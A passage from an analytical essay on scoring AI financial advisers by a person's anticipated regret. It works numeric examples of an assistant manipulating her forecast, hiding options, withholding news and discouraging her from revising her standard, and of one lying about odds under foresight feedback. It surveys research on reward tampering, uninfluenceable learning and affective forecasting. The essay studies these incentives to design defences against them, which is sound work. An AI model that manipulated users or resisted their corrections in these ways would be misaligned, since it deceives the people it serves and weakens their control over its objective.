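Fixing the standard in advance often just shifts the assistant's incentive to manipulate the woman. Suppose a designer asks her how much she expects to regret a lost gamble, writes down her answer and scores the assistant by it. The assistant then gains nothing by changing her mind, because the written answer stays the same. It may still gain by influencing her before the designer asks, or by changing the options and results that her answer applies to. If the designer asks again before each decision, the assistant may gain by influencing her next answer. Once an answer gives it a high score, it may gain by discouraging her from revising it.

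### Changing the forecast before anyone asks for it

Elicitation is the step at which someone asks for, measures or infers a person's standard. In the running example, the safe option pays 50, while the gamble pays 120 or 0 and scores 60 − 25k. The woman anticipates k = 0.6, so the gamble scores 45 and she should take the 50. Suppose the assistant can lower her anticipated k to 0.1 by talking with her, at a loss of 2 points.

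If the designer elicits k after the talk, talking and then gambling scores 60 − 2.5 − 2 = 55.5, which beats the 50 from the safe option. If the designer elicits k before the talk, the same plan scores 60 − 15 − 2 = 43. Talking and then taking the safe option scores 48, so the assistant does best to take the safe option without talking.

The talk pays whenever it brings her answer below 0.32, whether or not what the assistant tells her is true. The table compares the assistant's score with what she would actually get and feel:

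| When the designer elicits k | What the assistant does | Its score | Her total if she would feel k = 0.2 | Her total if she would feel k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the talk | Stays silent, takes the 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After the talk | Talks, then gambles | 55.5 | 53 | 43 |

The talk leaves her better off if she would feel only 0.2, because her forecast was too high, but it misleads her if she would feel 0.6, because her forecast was right. The assistant scores 55.5 either way. Even in the first case, the assistant has no reason to stop once her forecast is accurate, because lowering the forecast from 0.2 to 0.1 adds another 2.5 points.

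The AI may not need to mention regret. If it decides when and how to ask the person, it can wait for a day when she feels bold or ask just after a win.

### Changing what she can compare

Suppose the designer has recorded k = 0.6 before the assistant says anything. Her regret still depends on which options she had and which results she sees, and the assistant may control both.

Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, models someone who chooses a menu, then an option from it, and only afterwards learns how much she likes each option. Her regret is:

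R = K × (utility of the best option on the menu − utility of the option she chose)

In the main example, she is booking a restaurant and isn't sure of her own tastes. Either beef is worth 4 to her and chicken 1, or beef is worth 2 and chicken 4, with equal probability. On average, beef is worth 3 and chicken 2.5. At a restaurant that serves only beef, she gets 3 and has nothing to compare it with. At a restaurant that serves both, she still orders beef, but half the time she finds that chicken would have been 2 points better. That makes the visit worth 3 − K, so she prefers the beef-only restaurant. If K is above 0.5, she even prefers a restaurant that serves only chicken to one that serves both.

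Sarver's main axiom generalizes this. Adding an option never improves a menu that already contains one she expects to like at least as much. Her choices among menus fit the model exactly when they satisfy this axiom and three standard conditions on preferences. Regret changes which restaurant she picks but, as with the proportional penalty discussed earlier, never what she orders from a given menu.

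An assistant can raise its score without changing the recorded k by removing one of her options. The gamble scores 45 when the safe offer is also available, but 60 when it is the only option, because she then has nothing to compare it with. If letting the safe offer lapse without her noticing lowers the score by 2 points, the assistant would score 58, compared with 50 for taking the offer.

Hiding results works in a similar way. When the savings app always shows her the gamble's result, the gamble scores 45 and the safe option 29, as before. If the assistant uses 2 points to hide the result, the safe option scores 48 after that deduction, so the assistant gains 3 points over the gamble.

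Shortening a list can help the person in Sarver's model, who wants fewer options. But Sarver also considers an extension in which the person regrets her choice of menu too. If she knows that the safe offer lapsed and minds that just as much, the gamble scores 45 again, so letting the offer lapse doesn't change the score. Removing an option openly raises the score only to the extent that she stops comparing her outcome with it, while secret removal raises it however she would have felt had she known.

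The extension also makes it harder to infer the strength of her regret from her choices. Let K₁ be the strength of her regret over a choice from a menu and K₀ the strength of her regret over the choice of menu. Her choices among menus then reveal only K₁/(1 + K₀). With K₁ = 0.6 and K₀ = 0.5, she would look like someone with K = 0.4. A preference for short menus may not come from regret, because Sarver shows that some such preferences fit a model of temptation equally well.

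To remove these incentives, the designer has to record the options that count and the results she would normally see, as well as k, and the score must ignore any changes the assistant makes to those options or results. Counting every forgone result, seen or unseen, would also remove the gain from hiding results, but it would favour the gamble and so reverse the advice she wanted.

### Working on her between decisions

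Suppose she faces the same choice every week, and a form asks for her k each Monday before the assistant says anything. If the assistant talks to her that afternoon, it can't affect that week's score, but it can influence the k she enters the following Monday.

If a single talk after the first decision permanently lowers her k to 0.1, each of the following weeks scores 57.5 instead of 50. Over ten weeks the gain is 9 × 7.5 − 2 = 65.5. Any assistant that scores each week by that week's k and adds up the scores therefore has an incentive to lower her k, even though every decision meets the ex ante standard.

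An assistant would gain nothing from the talk if it scored all ten weeks by the first Monday's answer, or if it considered only the current week. But short-sighted planning may not prevent such influence if the developers select for long-run results. In the recommendation simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, a population of systems learns to predict what users will click on, and every ten steps copies of the best-scoring systems replace the worst. The researchers apply their correction to the score that decides which systems survive. Similarly, a company that kept whichever version of its assistant scored best last quarter could end up with one that makes customers less cautious, even if no version planned to do so.

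### Keeping her from revising the standard

Suppose the talk has worked, the recorded k is 0.1, and the assistant gambles every week for a score of 57.5. Then a friend loses money, and the woman thinks of raising her k to 0.6. If she did, the assistant would have to switch to the safe option, which scores 7.5 points a week less by the current standard. Like the assistant that kept her away from the settings page, it may have a reason to stop her from reconsidering. It could do this without lying, by praising her for being consistent or by no longer mentioning accounts that did better than hers.

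Scoring each week by that week's k doesn't help, because the assistant would still lose 7.5 points a week if she raised k. It would also gain by encouraging her to lower a recorded k of 0.6 to 0.1, which would raise its score from 50 to 57.5. The earlier remedy, planning as if today's standard will never change, removes both incentives.

### News she would rather not hear

One way to keep a person from revising her standard is to spare her bad news, and she might be grateful. *Regret and Information Avoidance* (Wang, 2023) cites studies in which people at risk of a disease avoid medical information and investors avoid financial information. Older research suggests that shoppers avoid information about products they considered but didn't buy.

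Wang's model explains such behaviour as a trade-off. News can help with the next decision, but it can also reveal that the last one was a mistake. For example, a student must choose a major before knowing which of two equally likely labour markets she will graduate into. With an economics degree she can take a job in banking, worth 110 in the first market and 60 in the second, or in consulting, worth 100 and 90. With a computer science degree she can only become a software engineer, which is worth 130 and 50.

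Suppose she studies economics. If she learns the state of the market before choosing a job, she takes banking in the first market and consulting in the second, for an average of 100. But in the first market she also discovers that computer science would have been worth 20 more, which lowers that average by 10K. If she learns nothing, she takes consulting, worth 95, and has no reason to think she chose the wrong major. So she prefers not to know when K is above 0.5.

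Such a student wants to avoid the news because of how she expects to feel, and her forecast may be wrong. If she anticipates K = 0.6, the news lowers the value of her situation from 95 to 94 by that forecast, so she avoids it. If she would actually feel K = 0.2, the news would have raised the value to 98. An assistant that withheld the news would look helpful because it would be doing what she would do herself, but it could leave her worse off.

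She also has to decide without knowing what the news is, whereas the assistant may know. If it reports results only when she chose well, she can infer from its silence that she chose badly, so the practice spares her only until she notices it. An assistant can withhold news without manipulating her if it follows a rule she chose, such as never reporting how rejected options did, as long as the rule covers good and bad news alike and she can lift it. Withholding whatever would lower its score is manipulation, even if she would have avoided much of the same news. The news it gains most from hiding may be the news that would make her change her standard.

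Wang's example also includes a better way to spare her regret. At a college that lets her take both majors, she can wait for the news and then choose among all three jobs. This option is worth 110 on average and leaves her nothing to regret. An assistant could often do the same by delaying a commitment until the results are known.

### Influence that the assistant gains nothing from

An assistant with none of these incentives could still change how she feels about regret. Carroll and colleagues define an incentive to influence someone broadly enough to include side effects. In an appendix, they contrast this with the narrower definition in *Agent Incentives*, which requires the influence itself to contribute to the agent's score.

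One example is an agent that is rewarded only for behaving randomly. Its objective has nothing to do with people, so under the narrow definition it has no incentive to influence anyone. But if random behaviour happens to shift people's preferences, every optimal policy will shift them, which is an incentive under the broad definition.

An assistant with k fixed at 0.1 for a year is in a similar position. It gambles every week, and the woman loses about half the time. The losses may make her dread gambling or get her used to it. The assistant's score is the same either way, so fixing the standard has removed the direct incentive to influence her attitude, but the losses still change it.

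How much this matters depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already meet influences from many directions. They also say stability can fail, for example when the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalize him. Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings are stable. Attitudes to regret may not be stable, since they concern the wins and losses that the assistant itself produces.

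### Asking before the assistant arrives

The simplest defence is to elicit the standard before the assistant has any contact with the person. Talking to the person afterwards then only lowers the assistant's score, as in the first row of the table above.

The drawback of asking her early is that her answer can't benefit from anything the assistant knows. Compared with answering after the talk, an early answer of 0.6 leaves her 3 points worse off if she would feel k = 0.2, and 7 points better off if she would feel 0.6. Whether asking early is worthwhile therefore depends on how accurately people forecast regret and how honest the assistant would be. A designer could have someone with no stake in the score inform her first, but this adds expense and gives that person the chance to influence her.

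An early answer also covers only the decisions that somebody foresaw. Asking again later brings back the incentive to prepare her for the question.

### Learning the standard without steering it

An assistant could instead keep learning about her standard during its work, under rules that stop it from steering what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function while they are already trying to maximize it. Let h be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, R a reward function, and μ a possible environment. The learning process is uninfluenceable if the probability it gives to each reward function has this form:

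P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over every possible μ

The correct reward function is then a fact about the world, and the agent's history only provides evidence about which world it is in. A weaker property, unriggability, requires only that the agent's policy cannot change the expected value of the reward function it learns.

They illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever answer the parent gives. The child would get a reward of 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor.

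- If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.
- If the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, the child chooses a reward function by choosing a parent, so the process is riggable.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, because the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree the result depends on the choice of parent.

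Unriggability alone does not stop an agent from changing its standard to make reward easier to earn. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player that earns a reward if its side wins, with a coin flip to decide which side it plays. Before the flip, it can arrange to earn the reward if its opponent wins instead. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the rewarded one, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

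Something similar could happen with regret. Suppose a coin flip will decide whether a gamble is available next week, and the assistant can arrange beforehand for the woman to answer 0.1 if the gamble is available and 0.6 if it isn't, or the reverse. Her average answer is 0.35 either way, but the first arrangement guarantees that the gamble will score 57.5 if it is available.

To keep the assistant from influencing her standard, the designer could define it as the k she held before the assistant first spoke to her. The assistant could still ask her for k after the talk, but it would have to treat her answer of 0.1 as a result of the talk and infer that her original k was 0.6.

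Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a gridworld with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on each side. Each step reduced the score by 0.1. When both parents were certain to say doctor, an agent with the riggable process never asked them. Its reward function was an equal mix of the rewards for the two careers until it asked, so it went directly to the money and scored 4.9. That result was worth −0.1 under the reward function it would have had if it had asked. An agent with an uninfluenceable process fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

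An assistant could avoid asking about regret for the same reason. If it assumes k = 0.3 until it asks, the gamble scores 52.5. If it expects her to answer 0.6, asking would leave it with the safe option, which scores 50, so it gets a higher score by not asking.

The main drawback of uninfluenceable learning is that designers must settle so much beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A settings page that lets the woman change her k at any time makes the process modifiable in this way, so protecting her standard from the assistant conflicts with letting her revise it freely.

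Another difficulty, Everitt and colleagues point out, is that an agent that learns the intended reward function directly needs a model of how the user's words and actions relate to it. The designer has to supply this model, because the intended reward function never appears in the data and so the agent can't learn the relation from data. Suppose a talk lowers her answer by 0.5 but the designer's model allows for only 0.2. The assistant would then infer k = 0.3 from her answer of 0.1 and take a gamble she would originally have refused. Such agents may also have an incentive to learn more about what the user wants. That is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that it could extend to forcibly interrogating her.

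### Scoring by what she would have wanted

Another defence scores real outcomes by a reward function from a hypothetical history. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward function written on a message in an envelope. If the agent maximizes the reward function somebody put there an hour ago, it can't influence its target. If it maximizes whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. But if it maximizes what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own message doesn't change the target.

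Everitt and colleagues define the hypothetical history by a fixed safe policy, which the designer chooses to have as little influence as possible. In their rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, this policy walks to the user and stays there. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have set in that case, then optimizes that function in the real world. For the woman, the safe policy might be to ask about regret each week and say nothing else.

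Unlike a single early answer, this standard can change with her. If she would have grown bolder anyway, by talking to friends, the assistant uses the lower k. If she grew bolder only because the assistant talked to her, it keeps k at 0.6, and talking and then gambling scores 43.

The assistant therefore needs to know how her attitude would have developed in a history that never happened. It may also ignore an important correction. Suppose she gambles, loses, finds the regret much worse than she expected, and asks the assistant to use k = 0.9. Under the safe policy she might never have gambled, so in that history she wouldn't have asked. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may ignore real updates. They suggest that it also plan as if its learning process will never change, so that it has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process with one that follows her current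 instructions.

### Leaving her mind out of the score's causes

The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues extend this idea to other parts of a person's mind. They score a plan as if a delicate state Z developed the way it would under some default behaviour. If Z is the reward function, they cover the counterfactual method above, but Z could also include the woman's mood when she answers, or what she knows about forgone results. If the savings app shows her those results by default, the assistant gains nothing by hiding them, because its plan is scored as if she sees them.

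The designer can estimate Z by simulating a default policy, by using a rule for how Z usually changes, or by holding it at its present value. In the recommendation simulation, all three reduced the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, though simulating a policy worked slightly better. Each added at most 15% to training time. The researchers left users' loyalty to the platform out of Z because a system may fairly earn loyalty through good service, and the correction barely affected how loyalty changed.

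The researchers wrote the simulation's rules of cause and effect themselves, but with real people, even a perfect experiment could not measure path-specific effects over more than one time step without further assumptions. The designer also has to observe Z, the part of the state that the AI should have no incentive to influence, which is hard when Z includes beliefs and feelings. The designer must also decide which parts of a person's mind belong in Z, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. If Z included a person's whole outlook, an assistant would have no incentive either to mislead her or to correct her mistakes.

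### When the ex ante standard does block the incentive

The aim of all these defences is a score like that of the penalty rule, in which a recorded cost of regret, c, depends only on the choice and on what each option yielded, with no path through the woman's mind. The assistant has no direct incentive to influence her if five conditions hold:

- The designer recorded c before the assistant could affect it, or reconstructs it in a way that cancels the assistant's influence. The assistant also can't gain by choosing whether, when or how to ask.
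- The list of options and the results that count as known to her are part of the record, so hiding either one leaves c unchanged.
- The same c scores every later decision that the present action could affect, and the assistant plans as if c will govern them all. It then gains nothing by preparing her for the next question or guarding the present answer.
- The cost c does not depend on what she later feels. If it is a weight on felt regret, the assistant can still gain by reassuring her after a loss.
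- Her state of mind does not affect the choice or the payoffs in some other way.

The last condition fails whenever the assistant needs her approval. Suppose she recorded k = 0.1 last year but now anticipates 0.6 and would refuse the gamble. The gamble is worth 57.5 by the recorded standard, and the assistant gets only 50 if she refuses. If a talk wins her consent and takes 2 points off the result, the assistant's score rises to 55.5, the same as in the first example, although the standard has not changed. The designer could remove this incentive by scoring the assistant's advice according to how she would have responded to it without the talk.

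## Experiments comparing predicted regret with felt regret

Recording a person's forecast before an assistant can influence it also preserves any mistake in the forecast. In the running example, the woman expects to feel 30 points of regret if she loses the gamble, but she would feel only 10. Real people might overestimate their regret, underestimate it, or predict it fairly accurately. Zeelenberg still considered this an open question in 1999. Psychologists have since tested it by comparing the regret people expect after a given result (A in the two scoring rules) with the regret people feel after that result (F).

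Research on affective forecasting, or how people predict their own feelings, suggests that people usually overestimate how strongly they will feel, an error Wilson and Gilbert (2005) call the impact bias. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, link it to the neglect of adaptation described earlier and to focalism, the habit of thinking too much about one event. Wilson and Gilbert also describe the opposite error, underestimating a feeling, which can occur when someone calm tries to imagine an intense state. For example, shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. A customer who calmly fills in a form about regret could likewise underestimate how much regret they will feel.

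### Near misses and clear misses

People expect to feel worse about missing a flight by five minutes than about missing it by an hour. Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) tested this intuition in *Looking forward to looking backward*. In the first of their four studies, students took part in a contest like the television show *The Price Is Right*. Each student arranged household products by price in two different orders and entered one. A loss was a near miss if the rejected order was correct, and a clear miss if both orders were wrong. Students who predicted their reactions expected more regret after a near miss, but students who lost reported no more regret after a near miss than after a clear one.

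In the other three studies, subway passengers overestimated how much more regret and self-blame they would feel after missing a train by a narrow margin than by a wide one. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people who pay to avoid regret may be buying "emotional insurance" they don't need.

The contest matches regret theory more closely. The theory adds no penalty for a clear miss, because the rejected option would have lost too, but for a near miss it adds a penalty based on the whole prize, which the rejected option would have won. If people feel the same regret in both cases, the rejected option has little effect on their feelings, and there is little reason to include a regret term in the ex post score of a lost gamble.

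Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, doubted that this result would hold in general, and their own experiment found the opposite. They pointed out that the earlier contest offered losers a decal worth about $1 as a consolation prize in place of a $40 T-shirt, and that losers rated their regret three minutes after hearing the result. Both features could have helped losers see the loss as a small win. In the subway study, too, people who missed a train could earn money by answering a questionnaire.

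Fernandez-Duque and Landers ran a similar contest with 92 psychology students, without a consolation prize or a delay. Some students played for $10 and lost, while others arranged the products but only imagined losing. Both groups marked their regret on a 225 mm line. Then they played a card game with nine good cards, each worth $1, and one bad card that wiped out their winnings. After turning over as many cards as they had planned, they could stop or risk one more.

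| Result of the contest | Students | Average regret (mm) | Declined the extra card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss, imagined | 19 | 104.4 | 33% |
| Near miss, experienced | 18 | 145.5 | 78% |
| Clear miss, imagined | 16 | 69.3 | 53% |
| Clear miss, experienced | 16 | 66.1 | 50% |

Felt regret after a near miss was 39% higher than imagined regret, while the two were about equal after a clear miss. The students who had actually had a near miss were also the most cautious in the card game, which supports the ratings. This support matters because some researchers doubt that people can separate regret from disappointment on a questionnaire.

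The table leaves out 23 students who doubted some part of the set-up, for example because they thought the games were rigged. Twelve of them had a near miss, and they reported less regret (95 mm on average) than the students who believed the set-up. Including these twelve would lower the near-miss group's average to about 125 mm, still above the imagined figure. But leaving out so many people from one group weakens the comparison, because the groups may no longer be alike.

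The gap may also have arisen because the students who imagined losing knew that no money was at stake. Fernandez-Duque and Landers checked this by asking another group to make forecasts as real contestants, and these students expected even less regret, about 87 mm. The researchers did not vary the consolation prize or the delay, so the experiment doesn't show why its result differs from the earlier one.

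### Negotiations, course marks and a rigged game

Sevdalis and Harvey (2007), in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, found that people overpredicted their regret in one study and marginally underpredicted it in another. In the first, people who made reasonably high offers in a negotiation but unexpectedly failed to get a deal felt less regret than they had predicted. In the second, students who had just finished some course work predicted how they would feel if their mark was above, equal to or below what they expected. The Association for Psychological Science's *Regrettably, Humans Mispredict Their Emotions After Decision Making* reports that the marks were higher than expected on average. Students who did better than expected had overpredicted their rejoicing and marginally underpredicted their regret.

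Sevdalis and Harvey advise people to discount both the regret and the rejoicing they anticipate. That would have helped the negotiators, but discounting regret would have made the students' forecasts slightly worse. The student result is weak evidence that people underpredict regret, since a student with a surprisingly good mark has little to regret. The overprediction of rejoicing may matter more to a designer who uses Bell's formula, which counts both feelings, because an assistant that corrected only the regret would still overvalue options that people expect to be delighted with.

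The size of the error may also depend on which part of regret people are predicting. Fifty-one psychology students at Central Washington University imagined losing the Monty Hall game, then played a version rigged so that they all lost. In this game, a player picks one of three doors, sees a losing door open, and decides whether to switch to the other closed door. Winners would supposedly enter a draw for a $25 gift card. Before and after playing, the students rated ten statements on a seven-point scale. Five were about feelings, such as wanting to kick themselves, and five were about thoughts, such as that another choice would have gone better.

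The students' forecasts of overall regret averaged 4.22, and their later ratings averaged 4.01. They overpredicted the feelings (3.31 against 2.98) but were nearly right about the thoughts (5.13 against 5.04). The difference between the two errors was not statistically significant in this experiment, but it was in a second one with 76 students.

Another 49 students played without making a forecast. Their regret averaged only 3.52, so the gap between predicted and felt regret was 0.70, compared with 0.21 for the students who made forecasts. People who make a forecast may later try to give an answer consistent with it, or the forecast may change how they feel. An assistant that asked for a forecast before every decision might therefore raise the regret it later measured.

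In the second experiment, some forecasters first wrote about the feelings they would have after losing, and others wrote about the thoughts they would have. Those who wrote about feelings predicted too much regret overall. The predictions of those who wrote about thoughts did not differ significantly from the regret players reported, but each group had about 25 people, so the experiment may have missed a smaller error.

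A designer can ask people whether they will think another option was better, and they can predict this fairly well, but the designer could already infer much of it from the payoffs. To apply the ex post standard, the designer needs to know how bad people will feel, which they predicted less well.

### Regret in everyday decisions

Contests and rigged games have small prizes, so researchers have also studied decisions in people's own lives. For *Regulation of Experienced and Anticipated Regret in Daily Decision Making* (2016), Bjälkebring, Västfjäll and colleagues had 108 people keep a web diary for eight days. Each day, participants rated their regret about one decision they had made and forecast their regret about one they still had to make. They regretted 30% of the past decisions and forecast regret for 70% of the future ones.

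These percentages describe different decisions, so they don't show that anyone's forecast was wrong. Suppose people forecast some regret for 70% of their decisions, correctly expecting to feel it only if the decision turns out badly. If 43% of those decisions turn out badly, they will feel regret after 30% of all their decisions. The woman with the gamble is in this position, because she expects regret if she loses but will win half the time.

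People who predict regret can also act to prevent it. Bjälkebring and colleagues report that participants successfully used several strategies to prevent or reduce regret. For example, someone who expects to regret buying a flat without a survey may order one and avoid that regret. If an assistant had dismissed her forecast as exaggerated, she might have skipped the survey.

*Regulation of experienced and anticipated regret for daily decisions* (2013) describes a diary study of 108 people aged 19 to 89. Older adults both anticipated and felt less regret than younger ones. The lower felt regret was linked to reappraising decisions after making them, and the lower anticipated regret to delaying decisions and expecting regret. An older customer who predicts little regret is therefore not necessarily underestimating how much she will feel.

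### A dispute over the questions

Many affective-forecasting studies ask about happiness, and Levine and colleagues argue that the usual questions make people look worse at forecasting than they are. A typical study asks people to imagine an event and predict how they will feel "in general" some time after it. Later, at that time, it asks how they feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to mean how they will feel about the event.

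Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, researchers asked 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain to predict how happy they would be if Obama won. In the days after his victory, some of the students rated their happiness in general and others rated their happiness about the result.

Both sides' predictions were too extreme compared with the general ratings. Against the ratings about the election, McCain's supporters' predictions were about right, and Obama's supporters had slightly underpredicted their happiness. The correlation between prediction and experience was 0.89 for the question about the election and 0.30 for the general one. The higher correlation is partly due to Obama's supporters being happier about his victory than McCain's were, so it may overstate how well forecasts distinguish between two supporters of the same candidate.

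In another study, 99 students answered a general forecasting question about the next election and then explained how they had understood it. Depending on the wording of the choices, 75% or 81% thought it was about the election result.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013) rejected this account in *The impact bias is alive and well*. They objected that the meta-analysis by Levine and colleagues left out contrary studies, misclassified others, merged conditions that were meant to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. They also thought that Levine and colleagues' new experiments had other explanations, including focalism.

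In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine and colleagues (2013) replied that they had never denied the impact bias. Even with their critics' coding, the error was larger when researchers asked a general question after a delay than when they asked about the event immediately. But for specific, immediate questions, Levine and colleagues' coding had put the average overprediction at about zero, while Wilson and Gilbert's put it at half a standard deviation, or 0.35 without the disputed studies. Only seven studies used such questions, so the meta-analysis is weak evidence that people predict their immediate reactions accurately.

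The reply also describes a new experiment on timing. One group read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Other groups read the article and then rated how they felt:

- People who answered immediately averaged 4.33, which was not significantly below the prediction.
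- People who first answered questions about the writing averaged 3.41.
- People who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

A delay could therefore explain some of the overprediction in the contest by Gilbert and colleagues, where losers waited three minutes. It doesn't explain why losers in the later contest felt more regret than others had imagined, since immediate reactions to the article did not exceed the forecasts.

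Questions about regret are harder to misread in the way Levine and colleagues describe, because they usually concern a particular decision. But what people do just before answering can change their answers. In one experiment in *Reducing the impact bias in judgments of post-decisional affect* (Sevdalis and Harvey, 2009), 96 students recalled a decision they regretted. Those who rated their regret straight away averaged 4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for those who first listed other events from the same time and 3.59 for those who first solved anagrams.

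In a further experiment with 85 students, merely rating their mood before and after recalling the decision had a similar effect. Students who rated their mood reported an average regret of 2.91, compared with 4.14 for those who did not. Sevdalis and Harvey suggest that almost any mental task interferes with judging the emotion. These experiments can't show whether the students felt less regret or only reported less.

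Regret also changes over much longer periods. Gilovich and Medvec (1994) found that people regret their actions more in the short term but their inaction more in the long run. A customer surveyed a week after losing money on an investment might regret making it, and years later regret the investments she never made. An ex post standard could therefore penalize either boldness or caution, depending on when the designer measures regret.

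### Whether news of the rejected option changes choices

Even when people forecast regret accurately, they may not let it affect what they choose. In the experiments by Zeelenberg and colleagues described earlier, people chose gambles partly to avoid learning that a rejected one had done better. In the card game, students who learned that their rejected order was correct became more cautious in their next decision, while those who learned that both orders were wrong did not. Among the first group, those who declined the extra card reported more regret than those who took it, but only four took it.

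The effect of anticipated regret can be fragile. In the regret lotteries run by Araujo and colleagues, students normally kept the same ticket numbers throughout a session. When they got new random numbers for every draw, they no longer valued regret lotteries differently from standard ones. Perhaps missing a prize hurts more when people think of the winning numbers as their own.

Araujo and colleagues also point out that field studies often compare a regret lottery with no reward. One such trial found that people were more likely to take their prescribed medicine when they could win a prize, but it could not separate the effect of regret from that of the prize. In a vaccination study, a regret lottery did no better than the control condition.

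People may feel strong regret even when regret has little effect on their choices. They may fail to anticipate it, or anticipate it and decide that it shouldn't matter. An assistant that inferred the woman's k from her choices could estimate it at near zero and still leave her miserable after a loss.

### Why one correction will not do

A designer who trusted the overprediction studies might halve every forecast. The woman's 0.6 would become 0.3, the gamble would score 52.5, and the assistant would take it. If her felt regret turned out to be 0.2, her total would be 55, which is 5 more than the safe option. But if her felt regret exceeded her forecast by 39%, as in the near-miss contest, k would be about 0.83 and her total only about 39. This treats distances on a line as amounts of feeling, so it is only an illustration. If these were the only two possibilities, halving her forecast would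 be worthwhile only if the chance of overprediction were above about 69%.

The evidence helps somewhat in estimating that chance. Fernandez-Duque and Landers note that studies in natural settings had consistently found that people overestimate how much regret they will initially feel, while laboratory results were mixed. They also cite a gambling experiment by Kermer and colleagues in which people expected to be unhappier ten minutes after losing money than losers actually were. That experiment resembles the woman's gamble, but it measured general unhappiness, not regret.

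She could also correctly predict how bad the regret will feel but not how often she will feel it. Suppose she expects to think about the loss six times, with 5 points of regret each time, but would actually think about it only twice. Her forecast of 30 points is then three times the actual total of 10, even though she is right about each moment. Levine and colleagues suspect that errors about frequency and duration, more than errors about intensity, may explain much of the impact bias.

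They also argue that intensity is often the better guide to decisions. Years after losing a child, parents may feel extreme distress only when they think about it, and their general mood may be much as it was before. That would not be a reason to take less care with their other children's safety. Carlson, Levine and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Using emotion to guide decisions* that people may rely on the kinds of emotional forecast they make most accurately. An assistant that corrected the woman's total might therefore be correcting a figure she hadn't used.

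If the assistant makes many similar choices for her, it could compare her forecasts with her later ratings, using the same question and the same delay. This would be better than applying a group average, but it would measure her regret only about outcomes that occurred. The forecasts might also influence the ratings, as they may have done in the Monty Hall game. If the assistant's score depended on her ratings, it would score higher by waiting a few minutes or giving her a mood questionnaire before asking, so someone else would have to set the procedure.

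An assistant could also credibly cite this research to make her less cautious. Sevdalis, Kokkinaki and Harvey (2008), in *Anticipating a regrettable purchase*, propose that marketers either help consumers anticipate regret more accurately or lead them to discount it. The first option could raise or lower a forecast of regret, while the second can only lower it. An assistant that scores higher when she gambles has a reason to tell her about the negotiators who overpredicted their regret and not about the students who underpredicted theirs. Her forecast could then become less accurate even if everything the assistant told her were true.

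Fernandez-Duque and Landers cite evidence that people underestimate how much they will regret following bad advice and overestimate how much they will regret refusing good advice. Both errors make people too willing to follow advice. If the same is true of advice from an AI, a customer's forecasts of regret would be biased towards accepting its recommendations, even if she recorded those forecasts before the AI said anything to her.

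## Language models trained on foresight and hindsight feedback

If developers use a customer's misjudged forecast to train the adviser, it affects more than her own decision. Developers commonly train language models, which are AI systems that produce text, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. People who rate advice immediately have to guess how well it will turn out, so the language model may learn to give advice that merely sounds promising.

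In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest direct test of an ex post standard. They trained some assistants on foresight feedback, a kind of ex ante standard that evaluators apply before they know the consequences of the advice. They trained others on hindsight feedback, which evaluators give after seeing the consequences or a simulation of them. The hindsight assistants served people much better, which seems to contradict the formal arguments for fixing a standard early.

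### Valuing a conversation before and after the outcome

In their model, a person talks with an assistant until time k and then acts. Her utility from what follows is:

U = Σ γᵗ · r(s_t, a_t; θ), summed from t = k to k + N

Here s_t is the state of the world, a_t is what she does, r is her reward, θ stands for her preferences, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so an evaluator has to average over the states the world might be in:

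Foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · EU(s, z; θ)

Hindsight value = Σ P(s) · EU(s, z; θ)

Here z is her state of mind after the conversation, and EU(s, z; θ) is the utility she can expect if the world is in state s and she acts on that state of mind. The formulas differ only in their probabilities. Foresight value uses b, her own beliefs, which the assistant could have just influenced. Hindsight value uses P, which comes from a world model, a program that predicts how things will turn out.

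Suppose, ignoring regret, that the gamble in the running example paid 80 instead of 120, making it worth 40 on average. After honest advice, the woman takes the safe 50, so the conversation's foresight and hindsight values are both 50. If the assistant tells her that she has a 90% chance of winning, she expects 72 and gambles. That conversation has a foresight value of 72 and a hindsight value of 40, so foresight feedback rewards the lie and hindsight feedback penalizes it.

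This works only if the assistant can't influence the world model as well. When the world model is a language model, Liang and colleagues keep it independent by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. A simulated customer reads the conversation and chooses a product, the world model simulates whether that product meets her needs, and the evaluator then gives feedback. The world model may make mistakes, but they don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant has no incentive to cause them.

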